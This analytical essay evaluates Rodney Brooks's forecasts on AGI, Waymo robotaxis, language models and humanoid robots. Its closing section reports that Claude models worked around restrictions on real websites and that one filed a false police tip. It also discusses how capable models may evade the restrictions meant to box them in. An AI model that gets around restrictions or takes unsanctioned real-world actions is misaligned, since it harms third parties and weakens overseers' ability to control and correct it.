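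Brooks did give a date for AGI separately, in Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). Ford asked leading AI researchers for the year by which AGI would have at least a 50 percent chance of existing. Brooks said 2200, the latest answer Ford received, while Kurzweil kept to 2029. Nobody can grade Brooks's answer within the 32 years his prediction exercise covers.

In May 2019, companies were admitting that self-driving cars would take much longer than they had promised. Brooks argued in a short blog post, "AGI Has Been Delayed", that anyone who accepted this delay should also expect AGI later, because an AGI should be able to do what people do, including drive. The argument works against forecasters who expect machines to match people at everything, but not against those who use AGI to mean a machine that can do intellectual work, because a machine could do mathematics or write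 software long before it could drive through a crowded street. Brooks's own 1990 argument from evolution supports this objection, since it treated expert reasoning as the easy part.

### Waymo and the taxi row

The most disputed prediction is about driverless taxis that offer "arbitrary pick and drop off locations" in at least part of one large American city. Brooks predicted they would arrive no earlier than 2032. In his January scorecard, Brooks (2025) conceded that Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date.

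Brooks responded with a new grade, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like ones he said would take longer but that depend on people whose involvement the companies do not disclose. By July 2026 his leading example was Waymo, and he wrote that in such cases "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions".

People help Waymo's cars. Remote staff look at camera images and can tell a stuck car to go around a truck, though they do not steer or brake. Gig workers earn about $20 to close a door that a passenger left open. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests for human confirmation that the staff fell behind, and stopped cars blocked intersections.

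Nobody outside Waymo knows how often its remote staff step in. In January 2025, Brooks relied on reports that they did so once every mile or two, and a year later on reports of once every few miles. Users of the technology forum Hacker News disputed the first figure in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a thread about that year's post. One argued that passengers would notice if their car kept stopping to wait for help. Another responded to Brooks's point that remote staff reduce the savings from having no driver. This user wrote that factories still needed an operator after automation but gained because one operator could run eight machines.

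Waymo has also grown well beyond a demonstration, giving four million rides in 2024. Brooks cites an outside estimate from August 2025 that totals about 1,800 cars in five cities, and he expected the company to reach ten cities in 2026. In May 2026 it pulled back from freeway driving after several safety incidents. By August it had a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, according to Brooks.

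Brooks's 2018 post supports him less than he claims. It does not mention remote staff, and it contrasts test cars that had two people in the front seats with Waymo's "actual unoccupied cars" in Phoenix, which suggests that he was thinking about who was inside. But he had ruled out remote operation by 1 January 2019, when he wrote in a comment that driverless means no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely". Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, used this condition to reject the service that Waymo had opened to the public in a Phoenix suburb, so he did not invent it to escape a loss in San Francisco. Still, as he says himself, Waymo's staff advise the cars more than they operate them.

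Brooks has a stronger case on two other phrases from 2018. He said the true test was whether the owners were making money. Waymo has annual revenue of about $350 million, but he cites no evidence that it makes a profit. He had also asked for arbitrary stopping places, but Waymo's cars choose where to stop and sometimes leave him half a block from his house in the rain.

None of this makes Brooks's prediction of "no earlier than 2032" accurate. If Waymo's service counts, he was eight years too pessimistic. If it doesn't, the prediction should remain unresolved, because a qualifying service could still launch before 2032 and prove him wrong. Yet Brooks leaves it out of his July 2026 list of remaining predictions.

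Brooks undercut his own position in the same post. He had also predicted that driverless taxis would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. In grading that prediction he agreed to count services with remote staff, which was generous because it made the prediction easier to prove wrong. By the same standard, his 2032 prediction is clearly wrong, unless he requires the service to be profitable.

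### What the grades measure

A "no earlier than" (NET) forecast can fail only if the event happens before the given date. Of the 43 rows, 33 have only a NET date or NIML ("not in my lifetime"), so Brooks cannot be wrong about them because of a delay. He does not accept that any of the 18 events in the car table has fully happened yet, so by his standards a forecaster who had written NET 2050 in every row of that table would have a perfect record so far.

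Brooks saw part of this problem himself. He had predicted a freeway lane reserved for driverless cars no earlier than 2021 and a garage where cars park themselves no earlier than 2023. Neither appeared before its date, but only because hardly anyone was trying to build them. In 2022 he asked whether he deserved credit for that, and he regraded his prediction for the lane as too optimistic.

Deadlines are a harder test, since a forecaster can miss them by expecting too much. Ten rows have one. Four of these are about what researchers or the press would be saying, including the row on the next big thing. The other six contain seven deadlines:

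| Event | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A private company flies people on a suborbital flight | 2018 | Virgin Galactic did so on 13 December 2018 |
| People reach orbit on a US booster | 2021 | SpaceX did so in 2020 |
| A second company does the same | 2022 | Boeing did so in June 2024 |
| Companies deploy a conversational agent with long-term context | 2025 | Missed, in Brooks's judgment |
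| Customers fly on suborbital trips more than once a week | 2026 | Missed; both companies paused their flights |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizable area | 2031 | Open; Brooks says it is "in grave danger" |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2040 | Open |

Five of Brooks's deadlines have come due. Two of the events happened on time, and three took longer than he expected. The sample is small, but it fits his own summary that he was a little too optimistic overall. It also suggests that he is better at spotting dates that are too early than at predicting when something will happen. He seems to have anticipated this risk, since he told a reader in 2018 that his only worry was having used too many BYs.

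That year a contributor to the forecasting site Metaculus asked Brooks to turn the dates into probabilities. He replied that he was "100% sure" the NET events would not happen before their dates. That was overconfident even apart from Waymo, because by January 2021 he had admitted that one "hot headed" date in the AI table was too pessimistic. Probabilities would have shown readers which dates he considered barely safe and which he considered certain to hold.

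Brooks also grades his own predictions. One Hacker News user wanted the forecasts on a third-party platform. The request for an outside judge is reasonable, because both the taxi row and the row on the next big thing depend on how Brooks now interprets his words. The writer Gwern joked that a rock bearing the words "nothing in AI ever works" could replace the yearly posts. The joke is unfair, since Brooks predicted a working conversational agent by 2025 and then marked himself down for it.

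In July 2026 he graded seven more dates before they fell due, some of them 18 months early. He marked six of them, all NET dates, correct. Electric cars were under 8.5 percent of sales, so that prediction was unlikely to fail in the months left. The 50-city prediction is slightly less certain, though Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to fifty in 2027 to prove it wrong. Two others concern robots that help elderly people with several physical tasks and robots that carry packages to the door, and he had seen no convincing demonstration of either. The seventh date was the 2026 deadline for frequent suborbital flights. He introduced it as a prediction that events had proved correct, but conceded a few paragraphs later that he had been too optimistic. He has promised to mention each prediction again when its date arrives, so readers can still check the early grades.

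Brooks's best defense is that he was responding to other people's predictions. In 2017 he collected public predictions about self-driving cars, mostly from executives. By his count, 18 of the 20 on his current list had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Brooks disagreed with promises like these when he predicted "no earlier than 2021", and he was right. The same holds for his prediction about cargo on Mars. Rows where nobody prominent had named an earlier date deserve much less credit, whatever their color.

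He also left the original post online and copied its tables into later scorecards, so anyone can compare them. The copies contain at least one error. The date for a first, restricted driverless taxi service was NET 2022 in the original and in the scorecards through January 2021, but NET 2021 from January 2022 onward, although he says he has never changed the dates. This does not affect his grade, because in his view no such service existed in either year.

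Some of Brooks's forecasts are not in his tables of dated predictions. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* (2024) quoted a warning from his January 2024 scorecard that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". He didn't grade this warning because he hadn't given it a date. Two years later, he wrote about the "massive investments" still going into AI and robotics.

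## Language models and humanoid robots, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text. Brooks judged such models by his 2015 rule that good performance on a task does not show the competence a person would need for it. In his January 2026 scorecard, he wrote that an LLM gives "something that sounds like an answer" because it has learned which word is likely to come next, not facts about the world.

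Brooks had run into the problem himself the first time he used ChatGPT, while adapting a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip, to Apple's new M1 processor. ChatGPT listed the system functions to call, with plausible names and detailed arguments, but the functions did not exist. When he asked for the documentation, he got an apology.

In a 2025 Newsweek interview, *The Myth Buster*, Brooks called LLMs' command of language "astonishing" but said they "don't know what's true". He expected companies to use an LLM as a front end that handles language and passes the work to other modules with fixed limits.

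He gave similar advice in January, writing that more training does not necessarily improve an LLM but "Boxing things in does." He meant surrounding the model with mechanisms that restrict its output or let people check it, such as citations a reader can follow. His best example was coding assistants, which had improved quickly over the previous year and no longer gave programmers the trouble ChatGPT had given him.

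The example is less clear than Brooks suggests. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, companies train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that this second stage teaches models to write code, solve science problems and behave honestly. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If he is right, coding assistants probably improved partly through more training, and some of what Brooks calls boxing in also happens during training.

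### Five predictions to 2036

*Five new technology predictions for the next decade* extended Brooks's list in spring 2025 with forecasts that run to 1 January 2036. One is about quantum computers, and one names Waymo and Amazon's Zoox as the only companies that matter for self-driving cars in the United States. The other three cover humanoid robots, neural computation and LLMs.

Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids would stay too dangerous to stand near unless someone invented new kinds of mechanical systems. The first prediction will be hard to grade, especially since he added in January 2026 that dexterity might improve markedly and still be "pathetic". In 2018 he had predicted that dexterous robot hands would arrive between 2030 and 2040. If he is right about 2036, they can arrive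 only in about the last four years of that period.

The prediction about neural computation concerns the basic unit of today's networks, which engineers had settled on by 1960. Each unit computes

y = f(a₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where the x's are its inputs, the w's are the weights that training adjusts, a₀ sets a threshold, and f squeezes the total into a fixed range. Brooks expects researchers to look hard for something better because of the cost. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars, and its weights fill more than a terabyte of memory, far too much for a phone or a cheap robot. He predicts several candidates by 2036 and no clear winner. That is a fairly safe bet, since every success of the existing networks makes it harder for a rival to displace them.

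He also predicted that LLMs that can explain which data led to an output would be key to deployments that are not "annoying/dangerous/stupid", and that companies would compete over the mechanisms that constrain the models. He could be wrong if training alone made the models reliable.

### The acceleration of 2026

Brooks's remark about training soon faced a test. The standard measure of pretraining is *loss*. At each point in a text, a model gives a probability to every piece of text that might come next. The loss over N pieces is

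L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came. Lower loss means better prediction.

In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, measured on the same unseen sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithm is natural, the typical probability of the correct next piece rose at a rate of about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent a year in the second.

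Pretraining was therefore still improving models, and at an increasing rate. The fall in loss does not mean that models became more truthful, because a model can get better at predicting code and still invent a function that does not exist. But Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, offered a more mundane explanation of the break. OpenAI, they argued, had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and once it solved the problem, two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power took effect together. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 in much the same way. On this account, the steep line reflects a backlog being cleared and should flatten. That would fit Brooks's view, since it resembles the burst of quick improvements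 he called a "gold rush phase" in August 2026. With less than a year of data after the break, nobody can yet tell whether it reflects a backlog or a lasting change of pace.

A mathematical proof is harder to reconcile with the idea that LLMs only sound right. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

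The models found the proof on 18 October, a day before the Lean version. Brooks could fairly call Lean an excellent box, since it rejects any argument that merely sounds right, but it can't supply the idea for a proof. So even if Brooks correctly describes how an LLM picks its next word, a reader can infer little from his description about what the whole system can do.

Two weeks after the announcement, Brooks (2026) granted in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* that neural networks and reinforcement learning were having "tremendous success after success". He argued that they might still stop producing new advances, as steam power did. People used steam to pump water out of mines from 1712, then to drive factories, trains and ships, and from 1884 to generate electricity with turbines. By about 1900 steam was no longer a source of new inventions, and it was the wrong technology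 for aircraft. Since a new technology takes decades to become practical, Brooks wanted researchers to work on successors to current AI now.

This is sensible advice about research, but hardly a forecast. Steam transformed the world several times before it reached its limits. Brooks wrote "We do not know" about when current learning methods will reach their limits and how far they can go.

That admission is hard to reconcile with his own timetable. In 2018 he gave AGI an even chance of existing by 2200. According to Fernholz's December 2025 New York Times profile, *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, Brooks now plans a book on why people won't create intelligence artificially for another 300 years. The two predictions may not be about quite the same thing, but the second date is more than a century later than the first, even though the machines had improved enormously since 2018. And if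 nobody knows how far present methods can go, there is no basis for saying that they will fall short for 300 years.

### Four abilities of children

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence*, a 2018 series of blog posts, Brooks named four abilities that researchers should aim for: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old.

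Language has improved the most of the four. Vision has improved too, at least for images on a screen. Current chatbots can recognize a Frisbee in a photograph and say whether a person can eat it, an example Brooks used in 2017. But a small child also uses vision to get around. In January 2026, Brooks knew of no laboratory robot suitable for a home that could navigate the clutter and handle even a single step. Children of three or four can do both in houses they have never seen. Social understanding is the hardest of the four to judge, because fluent conversation can hide its absence. Brooks sets a demanding standard for it. He wants an agent that keeps track of what has changed since yesterday and what is likely to change tomorrow.

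Dexterity is the furthest behind, which fits Brooks's 1990 argument from evolution. But he had also expected language to come easily only after a machine could move and sense, and LLMs learned it without a body. He concedes this in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He wrote that LLMs had none of the grounding in the real world that everyone expected them to need, and that the change was "head spinning" for most researchers, including him.

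### What video leaves out

The essay is mainly about Figure and Tesla, two companies that plan to train humanoid robots on video of people doing everyday tasks. They hope that learning from huge amounts of data will succeed here as it did in speech recognition, image labeling and language.

Brooks replies that engineers in those fields designed ways to process the signals instead of feeding them raw to a network. For speech, they cut the sound into frames about 25 milliseconds long and split each one into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep compressed speech intelligible. For images, they built networks that detect the same pattern anywhere in the picture, using a design based on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. For text, they broke words into about 50,000 common fragments. People had spent decades or centuries learning to record sound, pictures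 and words for someone far away. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

The human hand relies heavily on touch. It has about 17,000 pressure sensors of one class, including roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks points to two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

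He also thinks the companies are trying to learn the wrong thing. They train a *policy*, a rule that chooses the robot's action from its current sensor readings, but people seem to follow a plan when they use their hands and adjust it by touch as they go. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that he was confident both points, the wrong data and the wrong thing to learn, would hold for at least the next ten years. He was less sure of a third argument, that learning might not be the right approach to dexterity at all.

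Several readers objected. One pointed to Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity is very different from what a factory or a hospital requires. Nobody without touch could reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking. Another reader noted that losing an input you have always relied on is different from learning without it, which is a fair criticism of the match experiment.

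A third reader raised the best objection. Skeptics had said that no machine could master language from text alone, because words refer to things outside the text, but LLMs did. Robots might likewise learn to use their hands from enough video. Brooks's essay contains most of an answer. People write so that distant readers can understand them, so a text already contains what its readers need, whereas a video of a hand doesn't show how hard the fingers are pressing.

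This is a strong case against training on video alone, but it does not fully support his prediction, which covers every method until 2036. Companies can add touch sensors, and Brooks describes a promising device from MIT that holds a robot hand parallel to a person's own and records what the robot's fingers touch. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of the robot maker Agility Robotics, told Fernholz that a general-purpose robot could be valuable without human-level dexterity. That seems right for many factory jobs, but it gives less support to the claim that a humanoid can do *anything* a person can.

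### Why a bigger robot is more dangerous

Brooks also objects to humanoids that walk. Most balance by using powerful motors to push energy into stiff legs whenever they start to tip. If a robot falls anyway, its legs still carry that energy and can hit anyone nearby.

Small humanoid robots seem safe enough, but the danger grows quickly with size. If a robot 0.9 meters tall weighs 20 kilograms, doubling all its dimensions multiplies its mass by 2³ = 8, to 160 kilograms, so a leg swinging at the same speed hits with eight times the energy. Brooks uses this factor of eight and adds that the real one could be larger, because the bigger robot would need proportionally thicker legs. It would also fall from twice the height, with 16 times the energy. He advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size walking robot.

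Many companies have made their robots lighter, but a light robot can't carry much or hold up an elderly person getting out of bed, which is one of the main jobs its makers promise. The emergency stop button that industrial robots carry doesn't help either, since cutting the power may make a balancing robot fall.

A commenter writing on behalf of Agility Robotics said a 24-month plan for a robot that can safely work outside an enclosure was "conservative". Brooks told him not to hold his breath. The 24 months would end in autumn 2027, so this dispute should be settled long before 2036.

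### Ninety-six percent in a car factory

In March 2025 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, described the remaining problems with humanoids as "a few-years-away problem". Six months later Brooks wrote that profitable deployment of humanoids, even with minimal dexterity, was more than ten years away. Scientific American quoted both men to show how widely roboticists disagree.

The best new evidence came in November 2026, when *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Humanoids running DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of bulk bins on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. They succeeded 96 percent of the time. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, points out that the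 project was a proof of concept and that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran.

The trial still weakens Brooks's January complaint that humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work. Whether it also counts against his ten-year forecast depends on cost and reliability. If the 96 percent applies to each bracket and the failures are independent, a robot would get through 20 brackets without a mistake only about 44 percent of the time (0.96²⁰).

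Sorting brackets at a fixed station is much easier than working in a home, where the objects, the floor and the people keep changing. The model's results on other tasks tell a reader more about hands. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, gives before-and-after figures for three of them:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
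| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

In January Brooks had written that learning methods had "failed to accelerate" progress on robot hands with jointed fingers. These gains count against the spirit of that remark, because learning produced them from one model to the next. But a success rate of one in two at sweeping into a dustpan is still below a six-year-old's, and none of the three tasks involves finding an object by touch.

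Success rates are at least better evidence than videos. In September, Newman (2026) warned in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a demonstration video may show the one success in 100 attempts. He also observed that there was no robot equivalent of ChatGPT that ordinary people could try.

Brooks has money at stake in this argument. His company Robust.AI makes wheeled carts for warehouses, and he writes that investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will soon take over most human jobs. If they believed him about humanoids, his carts would be easier to fund. He also predicts that successful "humanoids" will end up with wheels, which suits his business. His financial interest is a reason to give less weight to his dates, which rest more on his own judgment, but it doesn't make his physics wrong, and his figures on touch come from other people's research.

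### Agents that worked around restrictions

In 2025 and 2026 Brooks discussed dangerous AI mainly as a problem of controlling products. He told Newsweek that people accept a machine only if they can step in and override it. *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* compared training such systems to "buying a random horse" and hoping that it will behave. Brooks had used horses to reassure people in 2017, but by 2025 he was using them as an example of poor engineering. He still puts AGI 300 years away, though, so he keeps his original reason for telling people to relax about superintelligence.

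The events of 2026 also bear on his 2014 list of what a malevolent AI would need, which included intent and hands or other tools. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published that October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July one model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

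Brooks can point out that the damage was slight. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and the false tip ended up marked as spam. Anthropic also responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, much the kind of adjustment Brooks had predicted in 2017 that people would make. These cases don't show a machine seeking power or resisting being switched off, which Russell's argument for catastrophe also requires.

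Russell's side can answer that Claude did not need malice to act as it did. It had a task, met an obstacle, and found another route through the Internet, without hands. This is a small-scale example of the behavior Russell warned about. Brooks's remedy of boxing models in with restrictions also gives less protection against a system that looks for ways around them, and more capable models are likely to find more of those ways.

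The Philadelphia case also shows a weakness in relying on gradual adaptation. People can correct only the failures they know about, and the police complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and report the false tip.
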